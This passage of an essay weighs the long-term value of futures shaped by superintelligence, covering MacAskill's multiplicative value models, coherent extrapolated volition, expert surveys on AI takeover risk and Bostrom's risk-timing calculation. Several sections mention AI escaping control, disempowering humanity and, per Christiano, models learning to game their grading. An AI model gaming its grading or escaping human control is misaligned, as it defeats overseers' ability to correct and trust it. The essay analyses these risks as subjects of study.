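Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost every human value but lack one:

| What the mind doesn't care about | What it might do with the universe |
|---|---|
| Novelty, because it doesn't get bored | Replay one excellent experience for ever |
| Whether its feelings match reality | Feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either |
| Conscious experience | Make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy |

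He isn't sure that the last case is possible. He claims that any one of several omissions would be enough to lose that much value, but he doesn't think every omission would be.

Well-meaning designers could leave something important out of a superintelligence's instructions because they had never needed to say it. In the early 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan a diet that would make him feel as full as possible. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the computer then recommended 200 stock cubes a day, because the program had no limit on salt. A human cook would have limited both without being told, but the computer searched every combination its instructions allowed, and the highest-scoring ones broke rules that Dantzig hadn't thought to write down. Dantzig could correct the instructions and try again, but people might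 not get that chance with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored, because exploring is useful only up to a point. Suppose someone will eat 10,000 more dinners in a city and cares only about how good the food is. She might try 200 restaurants and eat the other 9,800 dinners at the best one. A mind that valued exploration only as a means wouldn't want any more variety after that, though most people would.

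Yudkowsky also denies being narrow-minded about alien minds. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, so a mind without that value would have no reason to create it.

The argument applies most strongly to a single mind that pursues a fixed goal with almost complete power. If many minds shared power and each lacked a different value, the one that lacked boredom would ruin only the part it controlled. If people could still correct a mind, they could add the value it lacked.

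### Survival times flourishing

Yudkowsky's disasters happen when human values fail to reach the minds in charge. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays by a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues that most of the possible value could be lost even if human values do reach them. William MacAskill splits the prospects for the long-term future into two factors:

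expected value = chance of surviving × value if humanity survives

Extinction is worth 0%, and the best feasible future is worth 100%. The best feasible future is so good that only about one possible future in 10,000 would match it. A future worth 10% is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. "Surviving" means getting through this century without anything happening that makes the future almost worthless. A permanent takeover by machines with worthless goals would count as failing to survive, even if it left some people alive.

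MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10%, which are close to his own views:

| | Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Nobody has to fear for survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Any surviving future is the best feasible | 80% | 100% | 80% |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value, eliminating the risk to survival would add 2 percentage points to the future's expected value. Perfecting the surviving future while leaving that risk unchanged would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the surviving future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

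If S is the chance that humanity survives and F is the fraction of the best possible value it achieves if it does, perfecting the future adds S(1 − F) to expected value and ending the risk to survival adds F(1 − S). Perfecting the future adds more whenever S is larger than F. With S at 95% and F at 5%, it adds 361 times as much. But someone who gives humanity only a 5% chance of surviving, and agrees with MacAskill that F is 10%, should reach the opposite conclusion, because ending the risk would add 9.5 percentage points and perfecting the future 4.5.

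MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell add that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also have the worst prospects if they survive. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world or a badly run one. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%. The badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average value of the two futures is 10%. But the odds are 38 to 2 that someone who has just prevented a catastrophe is in the badly run world, so the future she has saved is worth only 1.9% on average.

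### Value as a product of factors

The case depends on F being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that it could be low because the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose there are ten factors and a civilisation scores 80% on each. If the value were the average, the future would be worth 80%. If it is the product, the future is worth

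0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. A civilisation would have to score 93% on every factor to reach half the possible value. To reach 90%, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a eutopia, it would have to score about 99% on every factor. Perfect scores on nine factors and 5% on the tenth would leave a future worth 5%.

One model scores each future by multiplying five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Three-quarters of the futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores about 0.48 or more.

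Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of factors. A universe full of happiness machines without freedom could be a poor future, and so could one full of free but miserable people. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain, and they think her wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary person than to the best lives. That is a bigger loss than averaging would suggest, but an ordinary life still has substantial value, so the right rule may lie between averaging and multiplying. The factors may also rise and fall together. A society that thought hard about how to treat animals would probably do the same for conscious machines.

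*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. A galaxy full of torture should have negative value, but a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. It also points out that hundreds of factors would make almost every future worthless compared with the best. With 200 factors at 80% each, the value falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The model's result therefore depends heavily on the number of factors, and nobody knows how to count them.

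### Catastrophes that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what could still be badly wrong with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth and beyond. In this future, people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

According to many moral views, the present world is already a catastrophe. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, and most religions hold that most people follow the wrong faith. These views can't all be right, but if any one of them is, most people are living through a moral disaster without recognising it.

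A richer and more powerful civilisation could make larger mistakes, and avoiding one could mean making another:

| Decision | One possible mistake | Another possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The status of digital minds | Owners treat conscious minds as ordinary software | Digital minds get full votes, soon outnumber people, and vote away something valuable in human ways of life |
| What makes a life go well | Machines feel bliss but have no friends and learn nothing | People live varied, striving lives with resources that could have produced far more happiness |
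| Who gets other star systems | Whoever arrives first keeps them | Everyone gets an equal share, and many people waste theirs or use it to do harm |
| Whether to settle the stars | People leave them empty, and countless good lives never happen | People spread suffering or destroy a wilderness that should have stayed untouched |

Digital minds are the most worrying case because the usual way of correcting such mistakes might fail. Enslaved people, workers and women helped win their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and designers could make digital minds that never want to. A mind built to enjoy serving its owner wouldn't complain even if it could have had a much better life.

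A loss of variety raises a similar problem. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future in which people live many different kinds of good life with one in which a designer finds the life with the highest wellbeing and copies it for everyone. Most people would strongly prefer the first. But if only total wellbeing matters, the second is at least as good, which has come to trouble MacAskill. Nobody in the second future would notice anything wrong, because everyone would be living an excellent life.

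### Is eutopia a small target or a large one?

The answer depends on a person's ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many.

Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a future can be very good and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. People could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a paradise that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of that value. Even filling all the galaxies with happy people might fall far short, because the best use of matter and energy could produce far more wellbeing than almost any other use.

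If value has a ceiling, a modest civilisation could get close to it, but a small amount of misery could still remove much of a future's value, depending on how bad things are counted. Suppose one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and one miserable solar system is enough to get halfway to an equally deep floor. If good and bad are scored separately and then added, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could reach the ceiling for good things and still end up with only about half the maximum value because of misery around a single star.

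If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, one miserable star hardly matters. This kind of view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. If millions of galaxies of misery exactly balanced millions of galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction on this view, but adding a single happy solar system would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, but they mostly consider views that can rank every future and quantify how much better one is than another. Someone might instead hold that a free, peaceful and happy world is good enough, and that it makes no sense to ask what fraction of a better world's value it achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't consider such views unreasonable, and on such views many different futures could count as eutopia.

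People can also hit a small target by aiming at it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligence a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition, instead of a list of values. Its designers would tell it to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition is to have box B.

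This could solve the problem of the forgotten value. Even if designers never thought of boredom, people who knew what was coming would still object to one endless experience.

But people's wishes might not agree. *Better Futures* compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. If it were entirely random, two people who started with the same views would on average end up ten times further apart after a hundred times as much reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal would then give the superintelligence few shared wishes to act on.

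Designers would also have to decide how much weight the extrapolation should give to strong feelings and how much to consistency, how far people may move from what they believe now, and whether animals and digital minds count. They could make a mistake like Dantzig's in each of these choices. The superintelligence would also have to follow the instruction faithfully, so designers could use coherent extrapolated volition as a goal only after they had solved much of the alignment problem.

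### Moral reflection after AGI

People could instead do the reflecting themselves, with help from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. An AI adviser could find arguments no philosopher has thought of. It could also settle disputes that are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising assisted dying only because they expect different effects on vulnerable patients.

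Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people who agree on the facts might still disagree on values. People today agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A civilisation with plenty of both would have to choose what to use them for, and someone who cares only about pleasure would choose very differently from someone who values knowledge.

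People might also ignore the advice. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, and an adviser tells you that after a million years of careful thought you would give the money to strangers. You might believe the adviser and still buy the present. Many people would also choose an adviser who started from their own religion or politics, as politicians do now.

Wealth might make people more generous, because someone who has everything she wants for herself loses little by giving the rest away. But MacAskill sees billionaires' behaviour as weak evidence against this. They own about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of what a 5% return would earn them. The evidence is weak partly because they reinvest most of their income, so gifts may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Wealth might also fail to make people more generous because better technology would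 give them new things to want for themselves, such as thousands of extra years of life.

The reflection might come too late. If the first people to control superintelligence fixed the rules permanently, later generations could discover a mistake in them but be unable to correct it.

### Trade between value systems

People who disagree about what is good might still reach a great future by trading with each other. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely route if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. In a simple moral trade, one person agrees to recycle if another stops littering. Groups could make much larger trades. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians could take the other galaxies, which would give each side nearly everything it hoped for. Shulman and Bostrom describe similar bargains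 between humans and digital minds.

Trade works best between people who want different things. Two sects that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have little to offer each other. Groups that value the universe in proportion to how much of it is used as they want would often struggle to trade for the same reason, unless they found a use that served both. For example, a group that cared only about bliss and another that cared only about wisdom might agree to create beings who were both blissful and wise.

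Threats could do more damage. A group that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless those who did handed over their resources. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and everything else goes well. The future loses only 2% of its possible value if a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, but its overall value is negative if suffering counts 100 times as much.

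Trade also requires someone with good values to have something to trade. If a few people held all the power, perhaps none of them would care about digital minds. A majority could also ban what a minority valued most, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for what Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls a viatopia, a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't recommend a final destination, but society can aim for a viatopia without choosing one, just as a teenager can see that a good education will help before she knows what she wants to do with her life.

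He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a particular ideal society. Past utopias often look horrible to later readers, and he expects today's would too. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", which tackles the most urgent problems one at a time. When large problems arrive together, that approach gives little guidance on choices such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make better decisions.

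His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade. People would also need to reflect on their values, keep many possible futures open, and make decisions in ways that favor better arguments. He and Toby Ord had earlier suggested one possible form of viatopia, a "long reflection" in which people in a safe and stable world debate what kind of future to create before committing to one.

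Parts of the list conflict with each other. Viatopia is supposed to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but open enough to change course. A constitution that permanently protected free debate would rule out any future that required changing the constitution. Somebody would also have to judge whether better arguments were winning, and a persuasive AI could make bad arguments look good.

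The hardest part of viatopia is reaching it, because a country that slowed down to reflect could fall behind one that didn't, as Bostrom's country that protects leisure falls behind its rival. Viatopia also doesn't answer the question about AI and disease that MacAskill puts to protopians. Someone who will die of a disease within five years has much less to gain from a wise and patient society than her grandchildren do.

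### Can a wonderful future be a failure?

On MacAskill's scale, a world without poverty, war or disease could be worth far less than 1% of the best future. The percentage measures only how far that world falls short of the best, and MacAskill agrees that it could be wonderful compared with the present. Such a low figure may seem absurd, because the people there would be just as happy whether or not something better had been possible. But a medieval peasant who dreamed of a land where nobody went hungry might think that today's rich countries had already achieved utopia, and few people who live in them would agree.

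The scale has consequences that are hard to accept. On a fussy view, a gamble with a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, could be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that something is wrong with this, and say that calling a gamble better doesn't mean anyone should take it. But anyone sure that the guaranteed utopia is better has reason to doubt the fussy view, and with it the claim that a happy, peaceful world has missed almost all the value it could have had.

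### How much depends on guesses?

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and by 2025 he had settled on 5–10%. Across the range of estimates he considers reasonable, perfecting the future could matter from 1.9 to 9,801 times as much as ending the risk to survival.

He can reply that the main claim holds whenever S is larger than F, so it doesn't need exact figures. Someone who thinks survival is likely but flourishing is not can accept the claim without believing the number 36. But people who think an aligned superintelligence would almost automatically create a near-best future would put F close to 100%, which would give them good reason to work on survival first.

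### Can anyone improve the odds?

MacAskill considers this the strongest objection. He and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel out. They also guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival. Those figures imply that flourishing should get much higher priority than survival, but MacAskill and Trammell claim only that it deserves at least roughly the same priority.

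According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the case for better futures depends on what people can do. The paper describes its proposals as only potential actions. Some would start with smaller versions of later decisions. For example, rules on who owns minerals from asteroids could set a precedent for who owns star systems. A 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents the character that companies give their AI systems as something people can already influence.

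MacAskill also points out that AI safety work looked hopeless a decade ago, when hardly any organisations did it, and that dozens do now. This shows that people can build a new field quickly, but not that the field has made AI safer. He adds that work on flourishing looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away. If progress becomes much faster within a year or two, as Christiano forecasts, there would be less time than that.

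Trying to steer the future could also cause the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent. A treaty that permanently settled the rights of digital minds might settle them wrongly. *Better Futures* therefore recommends explicitly temporary commitments. For example, an agreement on who may claim other star systems could lapse after twenty years, although whoever had gained most from it might by then be strong enough to refuse any change.

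## How likely is each outcome, and how much risk would be worth taking?

MacAskill's case depends on the chance that humanity survives and on how good the future will be if it does, and nobody can measure either. People have never built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers have instead asked experts for their judgement, and the answers depend heavily on who replies and on the exact wording of the question.

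### What surveys have found

The largest survey of experts is three years old. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The research group repeated the survey in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results as coming soon.

Newer figures come from a much smaller and more worried group: 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields who answered questions in February 2026, before a summit on existential security. An older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), is unusual because it asked 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk about lost value as well as survival.

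| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 16% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that people's inability to control AI causes this | 10% | 19% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
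| Specialists in AI risk, 2021 | The chance that the future is drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |

The two answers from 2023 are inconsistent. The chance that uncontrolled AI ruins humanity can't be larger than the chance that AI ruins humanity in any way, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different researchers answered each version of the question, and the mention of losing control may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

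Even careful researchers can misreport what a question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario and later corrected it. The average could be 23% even if every expert were certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario.

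Who is asked matters at least as much. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk entered the field because they thought the risk was high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, roughly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. AI Impacts surveyed a broader population, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links that survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. The link is a reason to check the survey's wording and sample, but it doesn't change the researchers' answers.

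Researchers who describe their worries in their own words rarely begin with extinction. The main coder for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* coded thousands of such answers by hand and concluded that most worries were more immediate and social. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%. A driver listing her worries may mention traffic jams and fuel prices, even though she knows she could die in a crash.

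The public is worried too. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries this year and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. These polls measure feelings, not estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% may both be very concerned.

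Hardly any of these questions cover a future in which people survive and keep their influence but lose most of what could have been good. The 2021 survey comes closest, but it counts only losses that happen because AI systems don't do what people intended. It wouldn't count the loss if a superintelligence built a mediocre world because its owners wanted one. Other researchers ask how people will live with AI but assume that they will survive. One expert complained about this in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), after receiving questions about human resilience. Nobody can say how likely experts think survival without value is until someone asks the same people both kinds of question.

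### What individual forecasts add

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". One listener may take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%. Other forecasters give numbers, but for different events. Musk gives a 10–20% chance that AI contributes to human extinction, while Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. An average of the two would have no clear meaning.

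Christiano knows a great deal about how companies train AI, so his forecast is a good reason to examine his argument that training rewards high scores rather than real help and that models are learning to game the grading. His forecast is much weaker evidence for any exact probability. Epoch AI's forecasters were mostly accurate about how AI would score in 2025 on tests related to AI research, but those forecasts concerned small steps from known results and could be checked within a year. A takeover would be a single event unlike anything before it, and three years without one would not refute a forecast that gave it a 30% chance in that time.

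### Where optimists and pessimists part

Two people who give very different probabilities may disagree about present facts, about what will happen, or about what is worth having. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which of these matters most. They used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models split each argument into its stated and unstated premises and sorted them by type. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a root if settling the others wouldn't remove it.

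| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Many good AIs can contain a bad one | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | AI will improve gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | People have found countermeasures to past technologies | 39% | 19% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 17% | 11% |

Definitions make up the rest. Facts are the most common premises but produce relatively few of the disagreements. Forecasts' share of the disagreements is more than twice their share of the premises.

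The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover if that work failed. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that never had a serious fault.

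Amadori and colleagues found a similar division between schools of thought. Some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others, and some expect superintelligence to escape control and end or permanently disempower humanity. Both groups forecast very fast progress, so they disagree mainly about whether the makers of superintelligence can stay in control. Experts who expect AI only to take over much human work usually forecast slower progress.

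Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and language models can misread an argument, but two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. A more important limit is that the study's main result concerns whether a disaster will happen. Sutton and Panickssery could agree on every forecast about artificial successors and still disagree about whether to welcome them. In a small sample of arguments about AI companions, Koçak and colleagues found that values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Evidence about how AI behaves could therefore bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer to agreement without resolving the disagreement between a successionist and someone who wants humanity to last.

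### Why detailed scenarios feel likelier than they are

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. Both events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events includes a suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

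*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* give dates, treaties, numbers of chips and causes of death. If a scenario contains 20 such details, and each has a 90% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Each extra detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to come true.

By the same arithmetic, a mistaken scenario is weak evidence against the broader fear behind it. An electrician who warns that a house with bad wiring may burn down doesn't have to know which socket will start the fire. If nobody dies from biological weapons in mid-2030, the ending of *AI 2027* will have been wrong, but people could still lose control in some other way.

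Scenarios are more useful for testing plans than for estimating probabilities. Anyone who writes out an agreement year by year has to say who inspects the data centres and what happens to the chips that inspectors can't find. But a slow loss of influence, or a comfortable future that misses most of its potential, makes a poor story because there is no single day on which everything goes wrong. People who judge likelihood by how vividly they can imagine an outcome will tend to underrate both.

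### Is this an old religious story?

Some critics think the choice between heaven and doom comes from religion rather than evidence. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats a mocking name for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks", and traces much speculation about AI to science fiction. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in religious prophecies of the end of the world and matches them to forecasts about AI. But a heart operation fits the same stages:

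| Stage | In forecasts about AI | In a heart operation |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Bodies age and minds are limited | The patient has heart disease |
| A prophecy | AI will free people from these limits | A doctor recommends surgery |
| A time of trials | People lose their jobs and society is in turmoil | The patient endures tests and pain |
| Survival at stake | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | The patient could die during surgery |
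| A rescue | Researchers solve alignment | The surgeon repairs the heart |
| A perfect world | People live in abundance, perhaps as uploads | The patient recovers |

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of old anxieties than for policy. That doesn't follow from the resemblance, because a story can fit the pattern and still describe a real danger. One of Thelot's examples is a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and one killed off most of the dinosaurs.

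Why people believe something can still affect how much their belief counts as evidence. People who would have expected an apocalypse whatever the evidence give others little reason to expect one. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and anyone who fears AI only because a respected person warned about it should take those failures seriously. But most of those predictions came from religious tradition, while warnings about AI also cite experiments, such as AISI's replays of an attack on a real software project. People can repeat and criticise these experiments without sharing anyone's hopes or fears.

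Grba also objects, on grounds unrelated to religion, that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* assumes a superintelligent machine is possible without explaining how it would emerge. Evidence can strengthen or weaken this objection, and it is weaker than it was in 2014 because AI does a growing share of AI research.

The religious comparison is most useful as a warning about what people leave out. A story with only two endings leaves out worlds that are pleasant but disappointing, or good for some people and bad for others. Thelot asks who would be saved, which is a good question even if every forecast about AI turns out to be true. Thelot points out that only people with access to the right technology could upload their minds or leave the planet.

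### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence could be in most people's interest even if it might kill everyone, because they will die anyway if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares humanity to a patient who needs a dangerous operation for a fatal disease, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

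Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. His simplest calculation has three steps:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, the average person would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400.
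3. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If L is the number of years they would have left after a success, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/L:

| Years left after a success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 45 | 11% |
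| 60 | 33% |
| 120, roughly what Amodei's forecast implies | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Better lives would raise these figures. If people had 60 years left and each year was twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk would be 67% instead of 33%.

Many people wouldn't accept such gambles even for themselves. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Some of his later models therefore give each extra year of life less weight than the one before, or give less weight to years far in the future. If there is no progress on safety, discounting future years by 3% a year changes a 50% risk from one worth taking at once to one never worth taking.

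### What changes if future people count?

The calculation above gives no weight to anyone who isn't yet alive. A small extension shows how much depends on this. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years with a steady population. That would mean a million years of future life for every person alive today. Let w be the weight of a future person's year compared with a living person's. If superintelligence would leave the future population unchanged, the gamble is worth taking when

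(1 − x) × (1,400 + 1,000,000w) > 40 + 1,000,000w

| Weight on future people | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| The same as living people | 0.14% |

On these assumptions, even someone who cares a hundred times more about the living should refuse a 20% risk. The figures would be higher if success also made future lives better. If those lives were twice as good, the break-even risk in the last row would be about 50%, provided the only options were to launch now or never launch.

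But people could wait while researchers make AI safer. If the average person has 40 years left, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative improvement of 2.5%, which roughly offsets the deaths. In the version of this model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting one year raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, and the best delay is more than nine years.

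In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole. Waiting is then much less dangerous, because an individual's death doesn't end humanity and only a disaster from some other cause would. If such a disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would be worth waiting about 29 years for the same 20% risk to fall below 1%. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept a far higher one.

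Bostrom's more elaborate models usually favour moving quickly until AI is ready, then pausing for a few months or years before full use. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. A longer pause could also backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. But even a short pause requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop without being overtaken, and Bostrom concedes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

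### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he was shocked to find Bostrom arguing for speed. In 2013, Bostrom had estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. Bostrom says openly that the new paper leaves future generations aside and doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats make it too easy to disown the conclusion after others have acted on it.

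In the comments on the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and he left the wish for the world's survival to later work. Another commenter doubted how strong that wish is, citing a study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues. When the researchers put the question in its simplest form, people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad, but more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

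One reader raised the more troubling case of a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. People would then live another 42 years on average, compared with 40 without it, so the simplest model would favour it, though almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Bostrom replied that the model covers only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing a dangerous technology to advance. His first point is correct, but it means that the 97% figure can't settle how much risk to accept.

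Readers also questioned the assumption that only superintelligence could deliver the medicine. Bostrom accepts that waiting would do much less harm if treatments for ageing came first. He thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Narrower AI that helped researchers develop such treatments could therefore save lives and make it less urgent to risk building superintelligence.

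Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A heart patient accepts the risk of surgery for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. People's interests would differ even if they all accepted Bostrom's assumptions. If success added 20 years to every life, the break-even risk would be about 69% for a woman with nine years left and about 24% for a grandson with 65 years left.
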